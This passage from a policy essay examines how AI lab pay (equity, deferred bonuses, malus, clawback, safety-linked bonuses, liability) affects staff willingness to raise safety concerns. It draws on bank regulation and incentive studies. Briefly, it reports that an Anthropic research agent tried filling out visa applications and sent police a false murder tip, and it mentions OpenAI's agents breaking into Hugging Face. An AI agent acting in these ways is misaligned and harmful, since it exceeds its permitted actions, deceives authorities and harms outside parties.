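Anthropic's charitable fund could strengthen this pressure at a particular share price. The fund holds 5% of the company, and the board may choose to add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, when the extra shares would be worth about $42 billion. For an employee who cares about what the fund supports, this works somewhat like a milestone bonus paid to charity.

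Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They no longer gain if the shares rise, but the nonprofit does. Donors could avoid giving a nonprofit a stake in the share price by selling their shares and donating the cash. The lock-up prevents many Anthropic employees from selling most of their shares until spring 2027.

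A pledge to give money away also doesn't remove the desire for influence. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. A founder who believes that Anthropic should lead the industry would have as much reason to compete after giving the money away as before.

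### Bankers' honesty and the effect of paying for good deeds

An industry's culture might change how people behave even if their pay stays the same. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested this in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* by asking 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn $20, which gave participants a reason to lie, and nobody could catch them because the tosses were private.

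Before the coin tosses, half of the bank employees answered questions about their jobs and half about their leisure time. The leisure group reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, about what chance would produce, while the job group reported winning 58.2%. Both groups were offered the same money, so the researchers attributed the difference to the norms that people associated with banking. Employees in other industries did not become less honest when they thought about their work.

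In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific. Thinking about work did not make these bankers significantly less honest. The results may differ because norms vary between countries, or the original result may have been a fluke. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks could refuse to take part, so the ones that agreed may have been unusually honest. The disagreement leaves no firm basis for claiming that banking makes people dishonest, let alone that working at an AI lab does.

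Other experiments suggest that payment can weaken a moral motive. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss area whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the question included an offer of compensation. Some residents apparently saw accepting the site as a civic duty until they were offered money for it.

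*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2008) found a similar effect among Swedish women. Without payment, 52% were willing to have the health check needed to become blood donors, compared with 30% when they were offered about $7 and 53% when they could give that money to charity. Payment had no clear effect on men. In the United States, however, *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) found that rewards at real blood drives brought in more donors.

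Large equity grants could make a lab employee see a release as a business decision when she might otherwise have seen it as a moral one. The Swedish result is weak evidence that pledging equity to charity could prevent this. But none of these studies can show whether equity weakens an evaluator's conscience, because they involved small payments for a single good deed, while lab staff receive millions for years of work, most of which raises no moral question.

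### Data that could separate the explanations

Labs already have most of the information needed to measure the effect of pay. They know when each employee received equity, when it vested and when she sold it. Many also keep records of safety objections, test results and release reviews. A researcher who could match these records, with names removed, could check whether the same person objects less in the weeks before a share sale and more afterward. That pattern would suggest an effect of pay, because her beliefs and loyalty to colleagues are unlikely to change on the same schedule.

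Some of the labs' rules would make good natural experiments. Under OpenAI's two-year rule for share sales, employees just short of the two-year mark and just past it should be similar in most respects, but only the second group can sell. If the second group raised fewer concerns before a sale, the chance to sell would be the likely reason.

Researchers could also compare staff hired just before and just after a funding round. If the round doubles the company's valuation, the earlier hires may receive twice as many shares for the same dollar grant. If the earlier hires objected less often, the difference would be hard to explain by optimists choosing to work at labs, because both groups chose the same lab at nearly the same time.

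The study would have to be large. If 2% of staff raise a formal objection in an ordinary month and only 1% do so in the month before a sale, researchers would need about 2,300 monthly employee records from each group of months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because one controversial launch can produce many objections at once. They would also have to survey staff anonymously about unspoken concerns, which the records would omit.

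An experiment could test for bias more directly. Evaluators at several labs could assess the same safety results, with a random half told that the model came from their own company and the rest that it came from a competitor. If evaluators were more lenient when told the model was their own company's, either equity or loyalty could be the cause. Comparing evaluators at the same company who hold different amounts of equity, including some paid only in cash, would help to distinguish the two.

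## Deferring pay, taking it back and tying it to safety

A lab can keep paying its staff in equity and bonuses but change when they receive the money and what could make them lose it. Banks have done this since the 2008 crisis. Deferral means paying an award years after the work it rewards. Malus means cancelling deferred pay before the employee receives it, and clawback means recovering pay the employee has already received.

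Ordinary vesting usually depends only on staying in the job. An engineer who skipped a safety test three years ago still receives her shares on schedule unless the company dismisses her. With malus, the company could cancel them.

### Bank rules in Britain and the EU

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, regulates the pay of "material risk takers", the employees whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risks. Under the PRA Rulebook, a large bank must defer at least 40% of these employees' bonuses for at least four years. If a bonus is £660,000 or more, the bank must defer 60% of the part above that amount. For a £1 million bonus, the bank must therefore defer at least £468,000 and can pay out no more than £117,000 of the deferred amount each year. Lower-paid employees with relatively small bonuses are exempt.

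The bank should reduce deferred pay if there is reasonable evidence of misbehavior or serious error, if risk management fails badly, or if financial results fall sharply. Clawback applies for seven years after the award, even if the employee has left. For senior managers, the bank can extend this period to ten years during an investigation.

In its guidance, the PRA also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of anyone who knew about a serious failure, or should have known, and did not promptly report it. This applies even if the bank lost no money.

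Until October 2025, some senior bank managers had to wait seven years to receive their deferred pay in full. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reduced the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered. The regulator's analysis found that 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking emerged within four years, but less than half within three. The other 30% emerge later, when the bank may already have paid the whole bonus and, if so, can recover money only through clawback.

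EU banks must generally defer 40% to 60% of a risk taker's bonus for four to five years. The EU also limits bonuses to one year's fixed pay, or two years' if shareholders approve. Britain abolished its version of this cap in 2023.

Banks do not always use these powers against the people in charge. The PRA's *CP16/24* (2024) reports that in 80% of the risk events that led banks to apply malus to some employees, no senior manager lost any pay. The regulator has since required banks to consider cutting pay further up the management chain. A lab could make the same mistake by cancelling an evaluator's bonus for a rushed test while letting the executive who set the deadline keep hers.

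Wells Fargo penalized its leaders for the unauthorized accounts only after regulators had made the scandal public. Its former chief executive, John Stumpf, forfeited $41 million of unvested stock in 2016, and the board took back another $28 million in 2017.

### The unfinished American rule

Section 956 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required six federal agencies to write joint rules on incentive pay at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. In May 2024, several of the agencies revived a 2016 proposal that would have required deferral, adjustments for risk, and forfeiture and clawback terms, according to the OCC (2024), one of the agencies. At the largest institutions, senior executives would have had to wait four years for 60% of their annual incentive pay.

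The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join the proposal. ABA Banking Journal (2024) quotes the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as saying that it would not advance without them. In March 2025, the FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish the proposal (FDIC, 2025). By September 2025, the rule had moved to the long-term agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

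A different Dodd-Frank rule already applies to listed AI companies. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any excess bonuses that its executives received because of the error. An unsafe release would not trigger the rule unless the accounts were also wrong. The rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes ordinary restricted stock units that vest over time.

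### How deferral affects the care people take

Deferral makes pay less valuable to the person waiting for it. Suppose a manager values money 10% less for each year she has to wait. A $500,000 bonus due in four years is worth about $328,000 to her today, and one due in ten years about $174,000. To match the value of $500,000 paid today, her employer would have to promise her about $762,000 in four years or $1.43 million in ten.

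*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) studies how a bank would respond to this cost. In the model, shareholders design a manager's contract in their own interests, and a regulator forces the bank to pay her later. Moderate deferral reliably makes her manage risk more carefully only if she has good job offers elsewhere. In that case, the bank has to offer attractive pay to keep her anyway, and paying it later lets more of it depend on how her decisions turn out.

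If she has no such offers, the bank has more freedom to reduce her incentives, and the effect depends on how quickly evidence about her decisions arrives. In the model, very long deferral always leads the manager to take less care, because it makes strong incentives so expensive that the bank chooses weaker ones.

AI researchers usually have excellent job offers, so moderate deferral may suit them better than it suits most employees. But this is an inference from a model of banks, and researchers with such offers can also leave for a lab that pays immediately.

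*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) compared British banks with companies that Britain's pay rules did not cover. After the rules took effect, the banks took less risk and contributed less to risk across the financial system, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Regulators changed many other banking rules after the crisis, so deferral may not explain all of the fall in risk.

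### Rare accidents and skipped tests

Suppose a lab defers an engineer's $500,000 bonus and will cancel it if her carelessness causes a serious accident. Her carelessness creates a 1% chance of an accident, and an accident would have a 60% chance of coming to light before the lab pays her. Being careless therefore costs her 1% × 60% × $500,000, or $3,000 on average. If the lab instead cancels the bonus when it catches her skipping a required test, and it has a 20% chance of catching her, skipping the test costs her $100,000 on average.

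| Reason for cancelling the bonus | Chance that she loses it | Average cost to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accident comes to light before payment | 0.6% | $3,000 |
| An accident comes to light at any time | 1% | $5,000 |
| A check on 5% of tests shows that she skipped one | 5% | $25,000 |
| A check on 20% of tests shows that she skipped one | 20% | $100,000 |

A longer deferral period could raise the employee's cost of causing an accident to at most $5,000. Checking one test in twenty would deter the employee five times as much. These figures rest on invented probabilities, but penalties for conduct will generally deter more than penalties for rare disasters, because a lab can check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong.

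Even $100,000 may not be enough. In the earlier launch bonus example, running one more test cost the engineer $150,000 on average because it might make her team miss the date. If the malus rule put another $500,000 at risk, running the test would be the better financial choice only if her chance of being caught skipping it were above 30%.

Penalties for conduct also work only where the lab has thought to write a rule. Staff may complete every required test but neglect a danger that none of the tests covers. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions*, Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu (2015) found a similar problem at companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. These companies used fewer accounting adjustments to improve their reported profits, but relied more on business decisions such as cutting research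 spending. A lab would therefore need a penalty for serious negligence that no specific rule describes, even though a small chance of losing pay would be a weak deterrent.

### Deferred pay can discourage honesty

Deferral can make it more expensive to object. Suppose the engineer receives a $500,000 award every year, and each award pays out in four equal annual parts. Just after her fourth award, and after each later one, she has $1.25 million still to be paid. If she would lose that money on dismissal, a 20% chance of being dismissed for sharing a concern outside the company adds $250,000 to the expected cost of sharing it.

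A lab could avoid this by letting departing staff keep their deferred pay. The engineer would still have to wait for it, and the lab could still cancel it if she skipped a required test, but she would not lose it by resigning in protest.

Someone would have to decide what counts as misconduct. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about whether they broke its rules on sensitive information. If managers could cancel deferred pay in such a dispute, they would have another way to punish critics. The PRA expects banks to let employees respond before a decision is made. A lab could go further by leaving the decision to people outside management who own none of its equity.

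Malus can also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Suppose the engineer realizes after a launch that she misread a test result. If reporting it would cost her the whole $500,000 bonus, she does better financially by staying quiet, because a 20% chance of discovery costs her $100,000 on average. If the lab limits the penalty for a prompt report to $50,000, she does better by reporting.

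American aviation uses a similar approach. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. Deliberate violations and crimes don't qualify. A lab could treat an honest error more leniently than a hidden one.

### Microsoft's security pay and Boeing's bonuses

Some companies tie part of employees' pay to safety from the start. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including those of senior American officials. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses, and that every employee's performance review would cover security.

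The amounts at stake were small compared with the leaders' stock. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and it paid him $5.2 million, about $5.5 million less than he could have received. The reduction equaled about 7% of his total pay, which still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mainly because of stock awards. Microsoft also began a large security program around the same time, so any later improvement would be hard to attribute to bonuses.

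In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, Boeing made safety and quality measures 60% of the score that determined annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. Previously, financial results had made up 75% of the score, and all operational measures, including safety and quality, had made up the other 25%. The new formula covered many ordinary employees as well as executives. Regulators also limited Boeing's production and increased inspections, so the effect of the bonus change is hard to isolate.

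Outsiders often cannot tell whether such awards are deserved. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) found that about half of the largest American companies tied executive pay to environmental, social and governance goals. Most of these companies disclosed too little for outsiders to assess whether executives had met the goals. A lab's safety bonus would be just as hard to judge if the lab did not publish its measures.

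### Bonuses for few injuries

Rewarding low injury rates can lead staff to report fewer injuries without preventing any. In *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace*, Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at three industrial facilities where managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% said one had caused them to miss work or have their duties restricted. Workers gave several reasons for not reporting, including fear of reprisal, so the study does not isolate the effect of rewards.

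In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) reviewed the research and found few rigorous studies. Experts it consulted thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries. The pressure not to report may be especially strong if one person's injury costs a whole team its bonus.

Injury rates can also distract managers from rarer, more serious dangers. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers there had relied on low personal injury rates as a sign of safety. The bonus plan included those rates but no measure of the risk of fires and explosions.

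Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010. The company still called that year its best ever for safety, based on its overall incident measures, and awarded its executives safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

### Measures an AI lab could use

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill out US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the company seems to have learned of this months later by searching its agents' logs. If Anthropic's staff had lost money for each incident, they would have had a reason not to search.

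The table suggests ways to limit this problem. They are based on failures in other industries, not on evidence from AI labs.

| Measure | How staff could meet it without improving safety | Version that is harder to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few reported incidents | Look for fewer incidents or leave them unreported | Reward prompt reports and thorough investigations |
| High scores on safety tests | Choose easy tests or train the model to pass them | Have a separate team choose the tests and keep them secret |
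| Flaws fixed before launch | Record fewer flaws or classify them as minor | Have people outside the product team classify them |
| Few flaws found by outside testers | Give testers less time or access | Agree on their time and access in advance |

Rewarding reports could produce hundreds of trivial ones. Software companies that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, through "bug bounties", deal with this by paying more for serious flaws and nothing for unimportant ones. A lab could do the same for its evaluators. Paying the engineers who build a model would be riskier, because they could gain by leaving flaws in it and finding them later.

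### Pay that behaves like debt

Some executives have pensions or deferred salaries that they could lose in a bankruptcy but that do not grow when the share price rises. Economists call this "inside debt" because it puts the executive in a position like a lender's, receiving a fixed amount if the company survives and possibly nothing if it fails.

*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt (pensions and deferred pay) relative to equity in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the financial crisis. But cautious banks may be more likely to offer large pensions, so the pay may not have caused the difference.

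Suppose a lab employee's pay is worth $10 million. An unsafe release would carry a 1% chance of destroying the company, while delaying it would lower the share price by 3%. The table shows how her costs change as debt-like pay replaces equity.

| Equity | Debt-like pay | Cost to her of delay | Average cost to her of release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $0 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| $5 million | $5 million | $150,000 | $100,000 |
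| $2 million | $8 million | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| $0 | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 |

She is better off with a delay if less than a third of her pay is equity. But if the accident would only halve the company's value, the company could probably still pay what it owed her. Her debt-like pay would then keep its full value, and any equity would again give her a reason to favor release.

In 2014, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a version that would apply to smaller failures. Banks would hold part of their senior employees' pay for up to a decade and use it first to pay any large fine. If 200 people at a lab each had $1 million in such a fund, a $50 million fine would reduce each person's share by $250,000. The same fine is 0.05% of the value of a $100 billion company, so it would reduce a $10 million equity stake by about $5,000.

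The shared fund would give senior staff a reason to watch one another for violations. It would also give them all a reason to hide violations from regulators, so its rules would need to be more lenient toward people who reported them.

### Equity that depends on a safe outcome

One commenter in the debate over evaluators' pay suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and beneficial. In a simpler version, an employee would wait ten years for her shares and lose all of them if her lab caused a serious accident in that time.

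This would make an accident more costly for her than for other shareholders. In the earlier example, an employee gained from release if the accident risk was below 6%. If an accident would take her whole stake, that limit would fall to 3%, so the condition changes her choice only if the risk is high or she would lose little by delaying.

Requiring AI to be beneficial as well as safe could weaken the effect, because a quick release might bring those benefits sooner. The shares could instead depend on whether any lab causes a serious accident. Staff would then have a reason to share safety methods with competitors, but would also bear risks they could not control. If an employee thought there was a 40% chance of a serious accident at some other lab, her lab would have to promise her about two-thirds more equity to make up for it.

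The contract would also have to define a serious accident. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents should cost all employees their equity. Billions of dollars would depend on the answer, so many of the people who knew most about an incident would have a reason to argue that it was minor.

### Liability and the share price

A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and employees who own its shares then bear part of the loss. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of harm to outsiders and the lab responsible is worth $100 billion. If the lab has to pay in full, an employee with $10 million of its equity loses $5 million. At a 1% chance of an accident, her expected loss is $50,000. If victims have only a one in five chance of winning in court, it falls to $10,000.

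Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, because they would not have to prove that the lab had been careless. Kahn compares it to the rule in many places that the owner of a tiger is responsible for anyone it hurts. He describes growing support for applying strict liability to AI, but warns that it might not work and could discourage companies from releasing open-source models.

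A liability payment of a given size reduces employees' wealth less at a larger company. If the same lab belonged to a parent company worth $2.5 trillion, the $50 billion payment would equal 2% of the parent's value, and the employee's $10 million stake would lose $200,000. The parent's owners would still bear the full $50 billion, so its board would have a strong reason to prevent the accident.

Liability gives junior staff at either company little reason to object, because each of them has little chance of changing the decision. It would influence them only if executives acted on their own concern about liability through testing rules, promotions or bonuses.

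Friedman proposes that labs cover one another's excess damages, with riskier labs paying larger shares. If an accident did $250 billion of harm and a $100 billion lab paid everything it had, the other labs would owe the remaining $150 billion. A second $100 billion lab with a 20% share would owe $30 billion, so an employee with a $10 million stake in it would lose $3 million.

Staff at the lab responsible would not lose more under this arrangement, because their equity could not fall below zero. Friedman instead expects companies to monitor one another and agree on safety practices. He does not discuss staff pay, but employees' equity would give them a personal interest in how safe their competitors were.

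### Regulating pay at AI labs

The AI rules and pledges described earlier focus on testing, disclosure and whistleblower protection. Stan lists the dated commitments that six companies made to the White House in December 2026. The commitments include forming internal teams to monitor model safety and setting minimum standards for technical controls, but none covers pay. California's SB 53 does not require labs to defer bonuses or tie them to safety.

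A rule modeled on British banking would first have to define whom it covers. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to consider their highest-paid 0.3% of staff, as well as people whose roles involve significant risks. At Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, 0.3% is about 16 people. They might not include an evaluator who is the only person running an important test, so a rule for labs would have to select people mainly by what they do.

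Labs in California would also find malus easier to use than clawback. State law generally prevents employers from taking back wages already paid. Since January 2026, another state law has restricted contracts that make workers repay money when they leave a job, with exceptions for some signing bonuses. A lab could avoid much of this difficulty by holding the money until the risk period ends and stating clearly that the employee has not earned it before then.

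Staff could avoid deferral by moving to a competitor. If a rival paid an engineer $500,000 immediately to replace her deferred bonus, she would escape both the wait and the risk of having the bonus cut before it was paid (malus). To address this in banking, the PRA Rulebook says a bank that replaces a new employee's deferred pay must agree to reduce the replacement award if her former employer finds that it would have cut the original for misconduct or a risk-management failure.

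This arrangement works because the same regulator covers both banks. AI labs that agreed among themselves to restrict pay could violate antitrust law. An American rule could not bind a foreign lab and might not cover a start-up founded by former staff. The increase in departures among British bank chiefs makes this objection more serious, although those executives did not necessarily leave for companies without deferral.

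Companies may also respond to deferral by paying higher salaries and smaller bonuses. The PRA believes that long deferral periods had this effect at banks, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Propose Shake-up to Bank Remuneration Rules*. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says that one reason for shortening deferral periods is to reverse the shift toward fixed pay. After Britain abolished its bonus cap, several banks announced plans to offer larger bonuses relative to salary.

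Higher salaries are a problem for banks because they are harder to cut than bonuses after misconduct or when the business is losing money. An AI lab that shifted pay from bonuses to salary would face the same problem, but its staff would have less to gain from a quick release. For example, if a lab replaced an engineer's $500,000 launch bonus with salary, it could no longer cancel the bonus if she skipped a test, but she would also lose the $150,000 incentive to skip it.
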